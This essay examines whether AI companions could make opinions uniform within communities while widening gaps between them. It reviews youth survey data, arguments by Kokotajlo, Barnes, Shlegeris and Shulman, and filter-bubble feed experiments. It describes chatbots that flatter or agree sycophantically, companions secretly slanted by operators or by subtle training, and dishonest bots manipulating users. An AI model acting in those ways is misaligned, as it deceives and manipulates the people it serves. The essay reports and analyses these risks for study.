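# AI companions, peer pressure and uniform opinion within communities

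## What is the worry, and what would count as its coming true?

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person uses for friendship, romance, comfort or advice over many conversations, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, which includes any AI system that gives a person companionship, whatever its designer intended. Replika and Character.AI are companion products, but many people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nearly all of these services use a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce language.

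People pick up many of their views from those around them, who disagree among themselves and bring in views from elsewhere. Some writers fear that if AI companions take over much of this conversation, people within each community will come to think alike while the views of different communities grow further apart. They expect the effect to be strongest in children who have a companion in the house while they learn to speak. Knox and colleagues propose a closely related harm, "reduced human social influence", as a hypothesis for others to test. In it, a larger share of the influence on people comes from AI systems rather than other humans.

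Opinion homogenisation occurs when opinions within a group become less varied, so a claim about it means little unless we know which group it covers. A community here can be a congregation, a town, the supporters of a party or the regulars of an online forum.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

The prediction that AI will "make people think the same" could mean three things. The whole world could converge on one view. Each community could converge on its own view, at some distance from the views of other communities. Or each person could hear their own opinion repeated back by AI, in which case nobody converges with anybody. The worry is about the second possibility, and a single measure of how much people disagree is not enough to identify it.

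A small example shows why. Take two communities of four people and ask everyone how far their region should restrict cars, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Community A answers 1, 3, 5 and 7. Community B answers 3, 5, 7 and 9. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A's mean is 4, its members stand 3, 1, 1 and 3 points away from it, and the squares 9, 1, 1 and 9 average to 5. B's mean is 6 and its variance is also 5. The mean of all eight people is 5, and each community's mean lies 1 point from that, which adds a variance of 1 between the communities. For communities of equal size the parts simply add up:

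total variance = average variance within communities + variance between community means

So the total variance is 6, of which 5 lies within communities and 1 between them. If everyone in A then moves to 2 and everyone in B to 8, the variance within communities falls to 0, because neighbours no longer disagree. Each community's mean is now 3 points from the overall mean, so the variance between communities is 9, and the total is also 9. A pollster who tracked only the total would see it rise from 6 to 9 and conclude that society had become more diverse, even though each community had become uniform.

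The table compares this with the other two outcomes. For the private echo, each companion is assumed to move its user one point further in the direction the user already leans, and to have no effect on a user at 5.

| Outcome | Community A | Community B | Variance within | Variance between | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| One view everywhere | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
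| One view in each community | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| A private echo for each person | 0, 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 10 | 9.19 | 1.56 | 10.75 |

The private echo and the uniform communities raise the total to fairly similar levels, but they have opposite effects inside a community. The echo leaves neighbours further apart than they began. So a chatbot that repeats each user's opinion back is, at first sight, evidence against the community version of the worry, though it could be evidence for it if the neighbours agreed to begin with. An echo might also make people surer of their opinions without changing them, and a survey of positions would miss that.

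We therefore need to track both the within-community spread, which is how far a community's members differ from each other, and the between-community gap, which is the distance between the communities' average opinions. In the uniform case, the gap grows from 2 points to 6. Either measure can change without the other.

Even measuring both the variance within communities and the gap between them can mislead, because people move between communities. If, from the same starting point, the person in A who answered 7 swaps places with the person in B who answered 3, the variance within communities drops from 5 to 2 and the gap grows from 2 points to 4, although none of the eight people has changed their mind. Like-minded people often seek each other out, with or without AI, so a study has to follow the same individuals over time to avoid mistaking sorting for persuasion.

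The worry would have come true if four conditions held across a range of questions, which is a fairly demanding standard. First, opinions converged within communities where people use companions heavily. Second, they converged more than in similar communities that use companions little. Third, the gap between communities held or grew. Fourth, the convergence happened because companions influenced people to change their views. If opinions converged within communities but the gap between communities shrank, that would point towards one view everywhere, which is a different problem with different remedies.

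### Bubbles, chambers and polarisation

Several older terms cover parts of this ground, and writers on AI borrow them freely.

A filter bubble is a narrow supply of information that automatic personalisation produces, often without the user's choice. For example, a man watches two videos against a new cycle lane, and a week later almost everything in his feed about the lane opposes it, though he may not notice. An echo chamber is a social setting whose members hear mostly each other and learn to distrust outside voices, such as a group chat of angry parents who read every letter from the head teacher as further proof of a cover-up. Showing the man an article in favour of the cycle lane might be enough to widen his view, but the letters don't sway the parents because they distrust the head teacher.

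Polarisation also comes in two kinds. In issue polarisation, groups move further apart on questions of policy or fact, as when two neighbouring towns that were both lukewarm about a wind farm end up with one firmly for it and the other firmly against it. Affective polarisation is growing dislike or distrust of people in the opposing group, whatever their positions. Two families who vote for rival parties may want nearly the same taxes and the same schools and still dread a marriage between their children. The variances above measure only issue polarisation.

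Pluralism is the lasting presence of differing reasonable views in a society, together with the institutions that let people hold and change them. An example is a town with several churches and many unbelievers, a newspaper that prints letters from all of them, and residents who can leave a congregation without losing their jobs or friends. High total variance does not guarantee pluralism. The society with everyone at 2 or 8 has plenty of variance, but anyone in it who begins to doubt will find nobody nearby who shares those doubts.

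### Where a chatbot's opinions come from

Whether a chatbot believes anything is a separate matter. Its replies do express positions, and those positions have four main sources.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. This makes the model more likely to produce text expressing views that appear often in that collection and in the languages that dominate it. At this stage, the model can continue a text in almost any voice, from a sermon to a party manifesto.

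Training on human ratings narrows that range. People compare several replies to the same message and mark the best one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies of the kind raters prefer. Developers also use other AI models as raters, with written guidelines. The raters' tastes and the guidelines therefore influence which opinions the chatbot voices, how firmly it voices them, and which it declines to voice. Raters who like agreement can also encourage sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user where agreement is not warranted.

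The operator's instructions come next. The operator, which is the company or group that offers the model to the public in an app, can place instructions before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. They might give the companion a name and personality, rule out certain subjects, or require it to take a particular position. For example, a religious publisher could instruct its app to answer moral questions according to the publisher's doctrine.

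The last is memory of the user. Many services store a profile or notes from earlier conversations and supply them to the model with each new message. This allows personalisation, which means fitting replies to stored information about the user. A note that someone keeps kosher will change the recipes they get, and a note about how they vote may change the answer to a question about immigration.

These sources push towards different outcomes. Everyone who uses a given model shares its training, so training text and ratings push towards one view everywhere. An operator's instructions reach all the users of one app, so if each community settles on its own app, those instructions push towards one view within each community. Memory seems likely to produce the private echo, but it can also produce the uniform community. Suppose the stored note records a user's church or party, and the model gives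 the answer it predicts a member of that group would like. Every member then gets roughly the same answer, including those who privately disagree with the rest.

### How many young people use companions

The broadest recent figures come from Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, which surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Which figure is relevant depends on how much repeated advice-seeking counts as companionship. About 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain use AI daily for any purpose, compared with almost 40% in Brazil, so the American surveys that dominate the subject describe some of the less frequent users.

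*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a study for the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, is the most quoted of those surveys. Of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. The questionnaire described companions as "digital friends or characters" for personal conversation, but it also counted ChatGPT or Claude when used that way. The 72% is too high if some teenagers included any chatbot they had ever tried. A follow-up question gives some reason to suspect they did, since only 33% said they used companions for social interaction or relationships, a category that includes practising conversation, and 9% described the companion as a friend or best friend.

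A few months later, Pew Research Center asked American teenagers of the same ages plainer questions for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). It found that 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The gap between 72% and 12% is surely due more to wording than to any change in teenagers over one summer. Adult figures vary with the question too. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that one in five Americans under 30 get emotional support from chatbots. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* found that 27% of adult internet users of all ages have "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI, a broad category that includes advice on important life issues.

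Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a Common Sense Media survey of younger children from October 2026. Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, including 36% of 9-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. About a quarter of the 9- to 12-year-olds used AI at least weekly. The survey covered only free time and counted chatbots and companions together. In an earlier Common Sense Media survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which was not limited to free time, 58% of the same age group had used chatbots. The earlier survey also covered use closer to companionship. Of the 9- to 12-year-olds who use AI, 29% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is a little under a quarter of all children that age.

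None of these surveys covers children under 9, but the worry is greatest for children who are still learning to talk. Knox and colleagues mention that the company Curio makes stuffed animals that use a language model to talk with children as young as 3.

For most of the young people in these surveys, companions are still a small part of social life. Among the teenage users whom Robb and Mann surveyed, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions and 6% spent less. In Common Sense Media's earlier survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 56% said they would turn first to a trusted adult about their feelings, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. Among those who often feel lonely, 14% chose a chatbot, so heavy reliance is probably concentrated among a minority with fewer people to talk to. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) describes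 a poll in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in which nearly half of those aged 11 to 25 had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, but that figure includes anyone who had done so even once.

How much people use AI companions is a poor guide to how much the companions influence them. A girl may chat with a companion every evening about a video game and never touch on a question that divides her town, while her brother asks a chatbot one question about religion and remembers the answer for years. Trust varies as well. Half of the teenagers Robb and Mann surveyed distrusted what companions told them, while 23% trusted it quite a bit or completely, and 13- and 14-year-olds were more trusting than older teenagers. A correlation would also not show which way the influence runs. Gallup's researchers found more loneliness among people who use AI as a friend but, as Gault notes,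 could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI companionship affects their social lives, or something else explains both. Similarly, if heavy users in some town agreed with each other unusually often, the reason might be that people who already think alike also like the same apps. Evidence of influence has to come from measuring the same people's opinions before and after they talk to an AI, preferably with people assigned at random to talk to it or not.

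## Who has argued that AI could make communities uniform, and how does the argument run?

The argument comes mainly from Daniel Kokotajlo, Beth Barnes and Buck Shlegeris, three researchers who work on the safety of advanced AI. They wrote between 2020 and 2025, and all three offered it as speculation rather than a finding. They were less interested in AI companions than in what happens to people's beliefs when persuasion takes little effort. Each contributed a different part of the argument.

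### Ideologies that become harder to leave

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Kokotajlo defines a persuasion tool as any technology that makes people easier to convince. His examples include recommendation feeds, chatbots that a company retrains to promote an ideology, and a "coach" that follows a conversation and advises one party on how to win over the other. He expected ideologies to spread through these tools, and their followers to use them on each other to ward off rival ideas. In a later exchange with readers, he added that many people would willingly use the tools on themselves. Hardly anyone would ask a machine to convert them to something they find absurd, but many might ask it to make them a more faithful Catholic or a more committed socialist.

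Kokotajlo thought the likely result was fewer and more powerful ideologies, because the big ones would have more money and data to build better tools. He also expected each ideology to become more unified, with fewer splinter groups, because whoever controlled the tools could standardise the message. One reader objected that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became "stickier", meaning harder to leave. Kokotajlo accepted this and said he had perhaps been wrong to stress the number.

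The concession brings Kokotajlo's argument closer to the worry about communities, since many sticky ideologies would stay distinct from each other, while a shrinking number would drift towards one view everywhere. But an ideology can keep its members without making them agree. A church that never loses a member can still be full of people who disagree about much else. Only his point about the standardised message predicts uniformity, and he gave it a single sentence.

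He expected gradual progress in persuasion and some improvement in people's defences, which he thought would leave society somewhat worse at working out what is true. He gave a 5% chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### Friends who never run out of time

In 2021 Barnes asked why existing persuasion has so little effect. She drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, though she warned that he might not share her conclusions.

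Barnes argued that advertising and propaganda have mixed results, and that evolution gives a reason to expect this. People whom strangers could easily persuade to act against their own interests would have fared badly, so a short message from an untrusted source should rarely change what people do. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, although Barnes conceded that good data on this are hard to find. She thought a shortage of personal conversation limits persuasion, since no party or church can give every member an attentive friend who is free every evening. AI companions remove that shortage, so AI could have a very large effect on opinion even if it never argued better than a person.

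Barnes described what merely "moderately competent" AI persuasion would look like. Someone gets an AI persona tailored to them and can talk to it as much as they like. After some months, there is a 50% chance that they have bonded with it emotionally and that it affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. Whoever runs the persona fully controls the opinions it conveys.

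The next step in the argument is that ideologies currently pass imperfectly from one person to another. A daughter raised in a strict faith keeps some of it, drops the awkward parts, and picks up other ideas at school. These changes limit the advantage of ideologies whose followers are pressed to recruit others and indoctrinate their children. Barnes argued that persuasive AI would make transmission more faithful, so the most aggressively spread ideologies would win more reliably and the truth of their claims would matter less.

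Parents would then have a reason to keep their children from talking to a rival group's AI companion, which could convert them. In the extreme case, Barnes foresaw "isolated ideological clades" (in biology, a clade is a branch of species that share an ancestor) with little ability to cooperate. The alternative extreme was a stable authoritarian state that uses the same methods on its whole population. Communities could become closed even if nobody wanted that, because two neighbouring families might both prefer open-minded children and still restrict what they hear for fear of each other's AI.

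Shulman gave his own version in a 2024 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He doubted that people would buy a service that openly offered to deceive them. But he thought someone certain of their religion might notice that the supposedly honest AI weakens people's faith, and ask a different AI to help manage what they read and whom they talk to. He thought this could matter a lot once companions are with people at all hours. He also argued that people who believe the Earth is a few thousand years old struggle to produce convincing material because very few scientists will defend that view, and that cheap AI labour would let them produce as much as they liked.

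### Cheap isolation

In 2025, Shlegeris asked what communities would do in a future that avoids the usual AI disasters. In his scenario, AI doesn't seize power, no person or government uses it to do so, and governments share the wealth widely enough that nobody needs to work. No authority decides how far people may use AI to protect their beliefs.

He expected the outside world to become more frightening. AI could try out new cultural positions far faster than human writers can, and could make entertainment that is much harder to put down. Manipulation would also spread. Today it is worth a skilled person's time to work out how to extract money from a billionaire, but not from a bus driver. When AI makes that labour nearly free, everyone will be worth targeting, and parents will have good reason to fear the outside world.

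AI would also make isolation easier. A family that wants to keep mainstream culture out must now vet books and films, find another curriculum and live near people who agree. The substitutes are often worse than the originals, because a small community has few talented writers. Shlegeris imagined an AI that writes ten thousand novels to the community's taste, teaches calculus superbly without mentioning evolution, and reads every message a child receives. Children from closed communities also tend to miss out on jobs and contacts later, a disadvantage that disappears if nobody has to work. Much longer lives would remove the last source of change, since the elders who set the rules would never hand over to their grandchildren.

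Shlegeris's argument requires far more to happen first than Barnes's does. Hers works with AI companions not much better than those now on sale. In his, isolation is easiest only after the end of work, and its permanence depends partly on the end of ageing. He said he was not confident in the scenario.

### The argument as five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

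1. People, including children, do a large share of their talking with AI.
2. This talk moves their opinions about as much as talk with a close friend or partner would.
3. A community can set the opinions that its members' AI expresses, and different communities choose different ones.
4. Communities want to do this, and their members go along with it.
5. Members then hold each other to the result, so that people whom the AI did not persuade conform anyway.

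If all five are true, opinions converge within each community while the communities stay apart or move further apart.

All of these claims are about how the world is or will be, rather than what would be good, but some are easier to test than others. Researchers can already measure how much people talk to AI, whether their opinions change afterwards and whether they conform to their peers. Whether a community can control its members' AI depends partly on technology and partly on laws and company policies, which may change quickly. The claim that communities will want such control is a forecast about motives. Barnes cited surveys from 2016 in which about 25% of people in Britain and about 40% in the United States would have been unhappy if their child married a supporter of the opposing party. That suggests many parents care about their children's politics, but it doesn't show that they would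 entrust their children's education to a partisan tutor.

The idea that peers would enforce uniformity is the least supported part of the argument. Shlegeris mentions that churches already encourage members to watch over each other's faith, but he presents this as laborious work that AI could take over. Sourati, a researcher quoted by USC Dornsife, comes closer to making this claim when discussing people who don't use language models themselves. If many people around them start to think and speak in a certain way, Sourati says, they will feel pressure to match it because it seems more credible or socially acceptable. But Sourati worries that everyone will become more alike, not that separate communities will each settle on their own view.

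The argument depends on this neglected premise more than it first appears, because persuasion alone need not make people more alike. Take the two communities from the example about restricting cars, where A answers 1, 3, 5 and 7 and B answers 3, 5, 7 and 9. Suppose A's companions lower everyone's answer by one point and B's raise everyone's by one. The gap between the averages doubles from 2 points to 4, but the variance within each community is still 5, because neighbours are as far apart as before. Suppose instead that A's companions draw each person halfway towards an official answer of 2. The answers become 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the variance drops to 1.25. Uniformity therefore requires an influence that moves dissenters more than conformists. Companions could have that effect, but so could neighbours who rebuke dissenters and leave conformists alone.

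The five claims are also less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five together would have a chance of about 17%. These odds are invented. The premises can also be partly true, so the real outcome could be a mild version of the worry. Kokotajlo thought even effects of a few percentage points would matter across a whole society.

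### Children who learn to speak with a machine

Barnes writes about AI tutors that help parents pass on their views and about parents who shield their children from rival AI. In both cases, the parents choose the opinions. She does not make the stronger claim that children who learn to talk with a companion will absorb its opinions along with its language, and that this will make each community uniform.

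The nearest published statement of this argument is in Grindal (2026), *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*. He describes how the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son Donald in the early 1930s. They wanted to see how human Gua would become, but stopped after nine months because Donald had begun to behave like a chimpanzee. Grindal argues that parents see something similar when a child picks up a classmate's habits, ways of speaking or values, and he asks why regular talk with an AI companion should be any different. His argument makes companions a source of values for small children, but communities would become uniform only if the companions within each one also expressed much the same values, and different ones from companions elsewhere. The Kelloggs' experiment is also weak support, since it involved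 one boy, who copied behaviour rather than opinions.

The paediatric surgeon Dana Suskind and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also warn about early childhood, but they fear other harms, and neither predicts that the children of one town will all end up with the same opinions. Suskind told Axios (*Chatbots' new job*, 2025) that early exposure to AI changes "the foundational wiring of the human brain". In her book on the subject, described in Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), she fears that children used to an endlessly patient machine will be unprepared for real relationships and worse at thinking critically. Speaking at Davos in January 2026, Harari called a childhood spent mostly with AI "from day zero" the "biggest and scariest psychological experiment in history", according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

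### Would reflection, or the developers, prevent it?

Many of Shlegeris's friends are more hopeful than he is. They expect that people with excellent advice and plenty of time would want their beliefs to follow the evidence, and that most would end up near secular liberalism, or at least open to changing their minds. Shlegeris replies that his friends are wrongly assuming everyone shares their temperament. He thinks most people will drop the principle that they should believe what a wiser, better-informed version of themselves would believe when it conflicts with a belief central to their identity. If a brilliant AI tells devout Christians that their faith is unfounded, for example, he expects them to switch to another AI.

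Shlegeris offers no data for this. Shulman describes in detail how people might use AI to protect their dogmas, but his best guess is that it will enormously improve public understanding and bring people largely into agreement on empirical truth. Both could be right if people agreed on facts but still disagreed about God or abortion. However, Shlegeris ends by imagining a Christian homeschool group in the year 3000 that still teaches that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old, which is a question of fact. The two men therefore disagree about whether people will keep rejecting a factual answer from an AI that they have found reliable about everything else.

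Wiblin gave another reason for doubt in the interview with Shulman, saying that many people have no strong ideology and find the idea of sealing off their own minds creepy. He also suggested that if committed groups in a free society each became more extreme in their own direction, it might not be catastrophic, because plenty of disagreement would remain. This offers some reassurance about society as a whole but none about the communities themselves, because the remaining disagreement would be between groups, and someone born into one of them might never encounter it.

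Another objection is that AI developers would not allow this. One reader of Shlegeris's essay argued that the principles OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published for their models' behavior require objectivity, so no mainstream model would help keep information from a congregation. Another reader disagreed. As they understood OpenAI's rules, a community's leaders could write hidden instructions for an app that kept unwelcome information from its users, and parents could have an AI tutor teach their children that the Earth is very young. But this reader would still have been somewhat surprised if governments and companies failed to find rules that prevented the worst cases.

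A third reader made what seems to me the better version of the objection.

One reader objected that no company will sell a chatbot that stops its users from ever talking to a different one, so most people will eventually try an honest chatbot, out of curiosity or by accident, and it will be good at persuading them to keep talking. Shlegeris answered that people will also encounter persuasive, dishonest chatbots that try to take their money. Sensible people will therefore have an AI monitor their own and their children's conversations with other AIs, and that AI can block the honest chatbot too. He also thought it illiberal for companies or governments to dictate how people should reflect, and noted that America already lets parents homeschool. The reader accepted the comparison but doubted that such isolation would spread widely enough to fracture society.

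### How much of this depends on companions?

Barnes thought the danger from persuasive AI was perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from standard alignment failure, in which capable AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. The two overlap, and she guessed that about a quarter of such failures would involve society-wide persuasion. She also noted that people who predict a collapse in public reasoning have usually been wrong, so she asked for stronger evidence than usual. She said that people profess some beliefs mainly to show they belong to a group, and that these beliefs are easier to change than convictions but affect behaviour less. A community could look uniform in a survey because its members all profess the same beliefs to show they belong.

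Kokotajlo agreed with most of Barnes's argument but thought she had put too much weight on companions. He was more worried about ordinary propaganda and censorship. In his made-up example, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of slanted media. Before AI, each weekly hour of such media moved a person 2 percentile points along the political spectrum, so five hours a week moved them 10 points. With AI, the same five hours would move them 20. If he is right, communities could become uniform even if nobody used AI companions, and comparing heavy and light users of companions would not reveal the main cause.

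### The forecasts for 2026

Barnes described pessimistic, central and optimistic futures five and ten years ahead. The five-year mark passed in 2026, and elements of all three have occurred.

In her pessimistic version, nearly all teenagers have tried a romantic chatbot by now and 30% of young single people have a companion they talk to regularly. American teenagers' use of companions comes fairly close to this on the broadest survey questions but falls well short on narrower ones. In her central version, assistants are useful but still obviously limited. That was too cautious, judging by *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which Kokotajlo calls this the year of the AI assistant and estimates that chatbots have billions of users.

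In Barnes's central version, assistants also learn to argue the user's side and caricature the other, because users reward them for it. *AI Chatbots*, from the child psychiatrists' association AACAP, similarly warns that makers often build companions to agree with their users. On its own, this reinforces each user's views but doesn't make a community uniform. In the pessimistic version, states also use bots to fake a majority opinion online. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, describes parts of the internet filling up with AI-run accounts, but nobody seems to know how far they distort people's sense of what others think. Kokotajlo admitted to Collier that he still reads random commenters to gauge public opinion, even though he knows they may be bots.

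The optimistic version includes a ban on romantic chatbots for under-18s. Companion apps face pressure for limits. Axios' *AI companions* (2026) reports that the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide testified to Congress about the apps, and The Star's *AI chatbots want to be friends* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media advises against companions for anyone under 18. Age limits alone may achieve little, since Grindal notes that most American teenagers have used a companion app, though the apps are officially for adults.

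Barnes's pessimistic ten-year future includes an AI preacher who helps people keep their faith, and a version of this already exists. *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2025) describes a boy who was asking the chatbot in his Bible app about sin. His mother was worried because she had wanted to have that conversation with him herself.

None of Barnes's five-year scenarios includes isolated communities, so their absence in 2026 doesn't count against her. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, written in 2021, did predict them for this year. It describes an internet split into four territories: the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin's Russia. Religious conservatives have built their own email, social network and news service. Most people stay in one territory and "conform their opinions to whatever opinions are promoted there".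 This is the clearest published picture of uniform communities, but it was wrong. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on AI propaganda, although he was still very unsure how large its effects have been. Much else in his forecast came true, which makes the miss informative.

He suggested that technology companies no longer wanted to steer opinion and now hedge between political factions. Collier offered another reason, which is also relevant to whether communities can control their AI at all. Models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers on many controversial questions, apparently because they learn from similar texts, and attempts to give the chatbot Grok a different slant have had limited success. Kokotajlo replied that a competent attempt would slant the answers too slightly for outsiders to notice, though he doubted that any company was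 making one.

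## What did research on filter bubbles find, and does it apply to chatbots?

Researchers have had fifteen years to test a worry that closely resembles the one about AI companions. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser argued that search engines and social networks had begun to select different information for each person based on what that person had clicked on before. His fear is closer to each person hearing their own views repeated than to a whole community thinking alike, since two neighbours with different habits would get different selections.

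The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried instead about people who talk mostly with others who agree with them. Most of the arguments they hear favour the side they already lean towards, so they move further that way. Sunstein (2009) adds that a group that isolates itself can dismiss whatever outsiders say, leaving nothing to interrupt this shift. Like-minded groups can give an unpopular minority somewhere to work out its views, but Sunstein thought they often produce extreme movements.

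To test the idea, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie brought together about sixty Colorado citizens in the summer of 2005 to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, mostly in groups of six (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*). Some groups came from Boulder, which is largely liberal, and the others from Colorado Springs, which is largely conservative. After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. The gap between the two cities grew, and the members of each group agreed with each other more than before.

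This is the pattern people worry AI companions will produce, and it appeared without any software. The study was small, though, and opinions that shift during a discussion may shift back later.

### Do people live in bubbles?

Pariser argued that software narrows what people see, and that this narrowing changes what they think. Whether studies find the narrowing depends a lot on how they measure it. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 129 studies. Those that map who follows or shares whom tend to find echo chambers, because people with similar views connect with each other, whereas those that record what people see or survey them about the media they use tend not to. A woman who reposts only left-wing politicians appears to be in an echo chamber on a map of reposts, even if she watches the evening news and works with conservatives.

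The same data can support arguments both for and against the existence of echo chambers. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used Facebook's records for all its active adult users in the United States. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and only 14.7% from the other side, which suggests an echo chamber. However, only about one user in five got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, and political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

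Researchers also disagree about how much of this separation the software causes. One team reported that Facebook's ranking increases political segregation among its users. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a post about a letter in the journal *Science*, solomonmg replied that the team greatly overstated the ranking's influence by scoring the politics of whole websites.

Anyone who studies AI companions will face the same problem. A month of someone's chat logs might contain only agreement with their views, even if that person argues with a sister over dinner every Sunday.

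### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

The largest tests of whether feeds change minds took place during the 2020 American election. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics to alter the feeds of users who agreed to take part. In one experiment, they switched people from the usual ranking to a feed with the newest posts first. The sample was 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and the experiment ran from October to December (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

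Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter bubble more directly, with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, they ranked posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in half of the users' feeds. Such posts made up 36.2% of those feeds, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The users whose feeds were changed saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. But none of the eight main measures of attitudes changed, including dislike of the other party, how extreme their views were and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out an average shift of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which would be about 0.3 points in the example of the eight people who rated car restrictions from 0 to 10.

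The users also offset some of the change, because they saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to click on, like or share each one. The posts that replaced them came more from sources with no clear leaning than from the other side, whose share rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%.

Critics accused YouTube of leading viewers towards ever more extreme videos, which gave it a worse reputation than Facebook. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of the site and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In three of these, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Depending on the participant's group, either two or three of the four recommendations took the same side as the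 video they had just seen.

The more slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Opinions moved in only one of the three experiments, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos, and the team compared sequences that grew more extreme with sequences that did not. The escalation made no detectable difference. Moderates did move slightly towards whichever side the videos took, so one-sided videos had some influence.

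Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, had clearer effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the feeds of American users during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. A browser extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others', with a separate control group for each change. The study appeared in 2024 as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* and in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

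The experiment had 1,256 participants and altered their feeds for only a week. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift with at least three years of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party. About three-quarters noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X.

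*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking without the company's cooperation. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved to the right. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or their dislike of the other party.

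### Why the results differ

| What the researchers changed | Length | What happened to attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first (Facebook, Instagram) | About 3 months | No detectable change |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources (Facebook) | 3 months | No detectable change |
| Three like-minded recommendations out of four instead of two (imitation YouTube) | About 23 minutes | Little or no change on the issue |
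| Fewer or more hostile political posts (X) | 1 week | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Algorithm switched on (X) | 7 weeks | Policy and news opinions moved right, feelings about the parties did not |
| Algorithm switched off (X) | 7 weeks | No detectable change |

The length of the experiments explains little of the difference in their results. People's attitudes didn't change over three months on Facebook, but a week of reordered posts on X changed how they felt about the other party. Sample size doesn't explain the difference either. Switching on X's algorithm had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions about policy and current news, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of about that size on their own measures.

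The more important difference is what the researchers changed in people's feeds. Nyhan and colleagues sorted posts by the politics of whoever posted them, so a conservative cousin's holiday photos counted as like-minded content for a conservative user. Piccardi and colleagues picked out the posts most likely to make people angry. About a third of all posts in their participants' feeds were political, far more than in the Nyhan study. Pariser's filter bubble is mostly about whose posts people see, but these results suggest that the tone of the posts has more effect on how people feel about their opponents.

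Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that party loyalty and dislike of the other side are too stable to change in a few weeks, while opinions on a current news story change more easily. The week-long experiment on X shows that dislike can change when researchers target hostile posts directly. A study that measured only party loyalty would have missed both effects.

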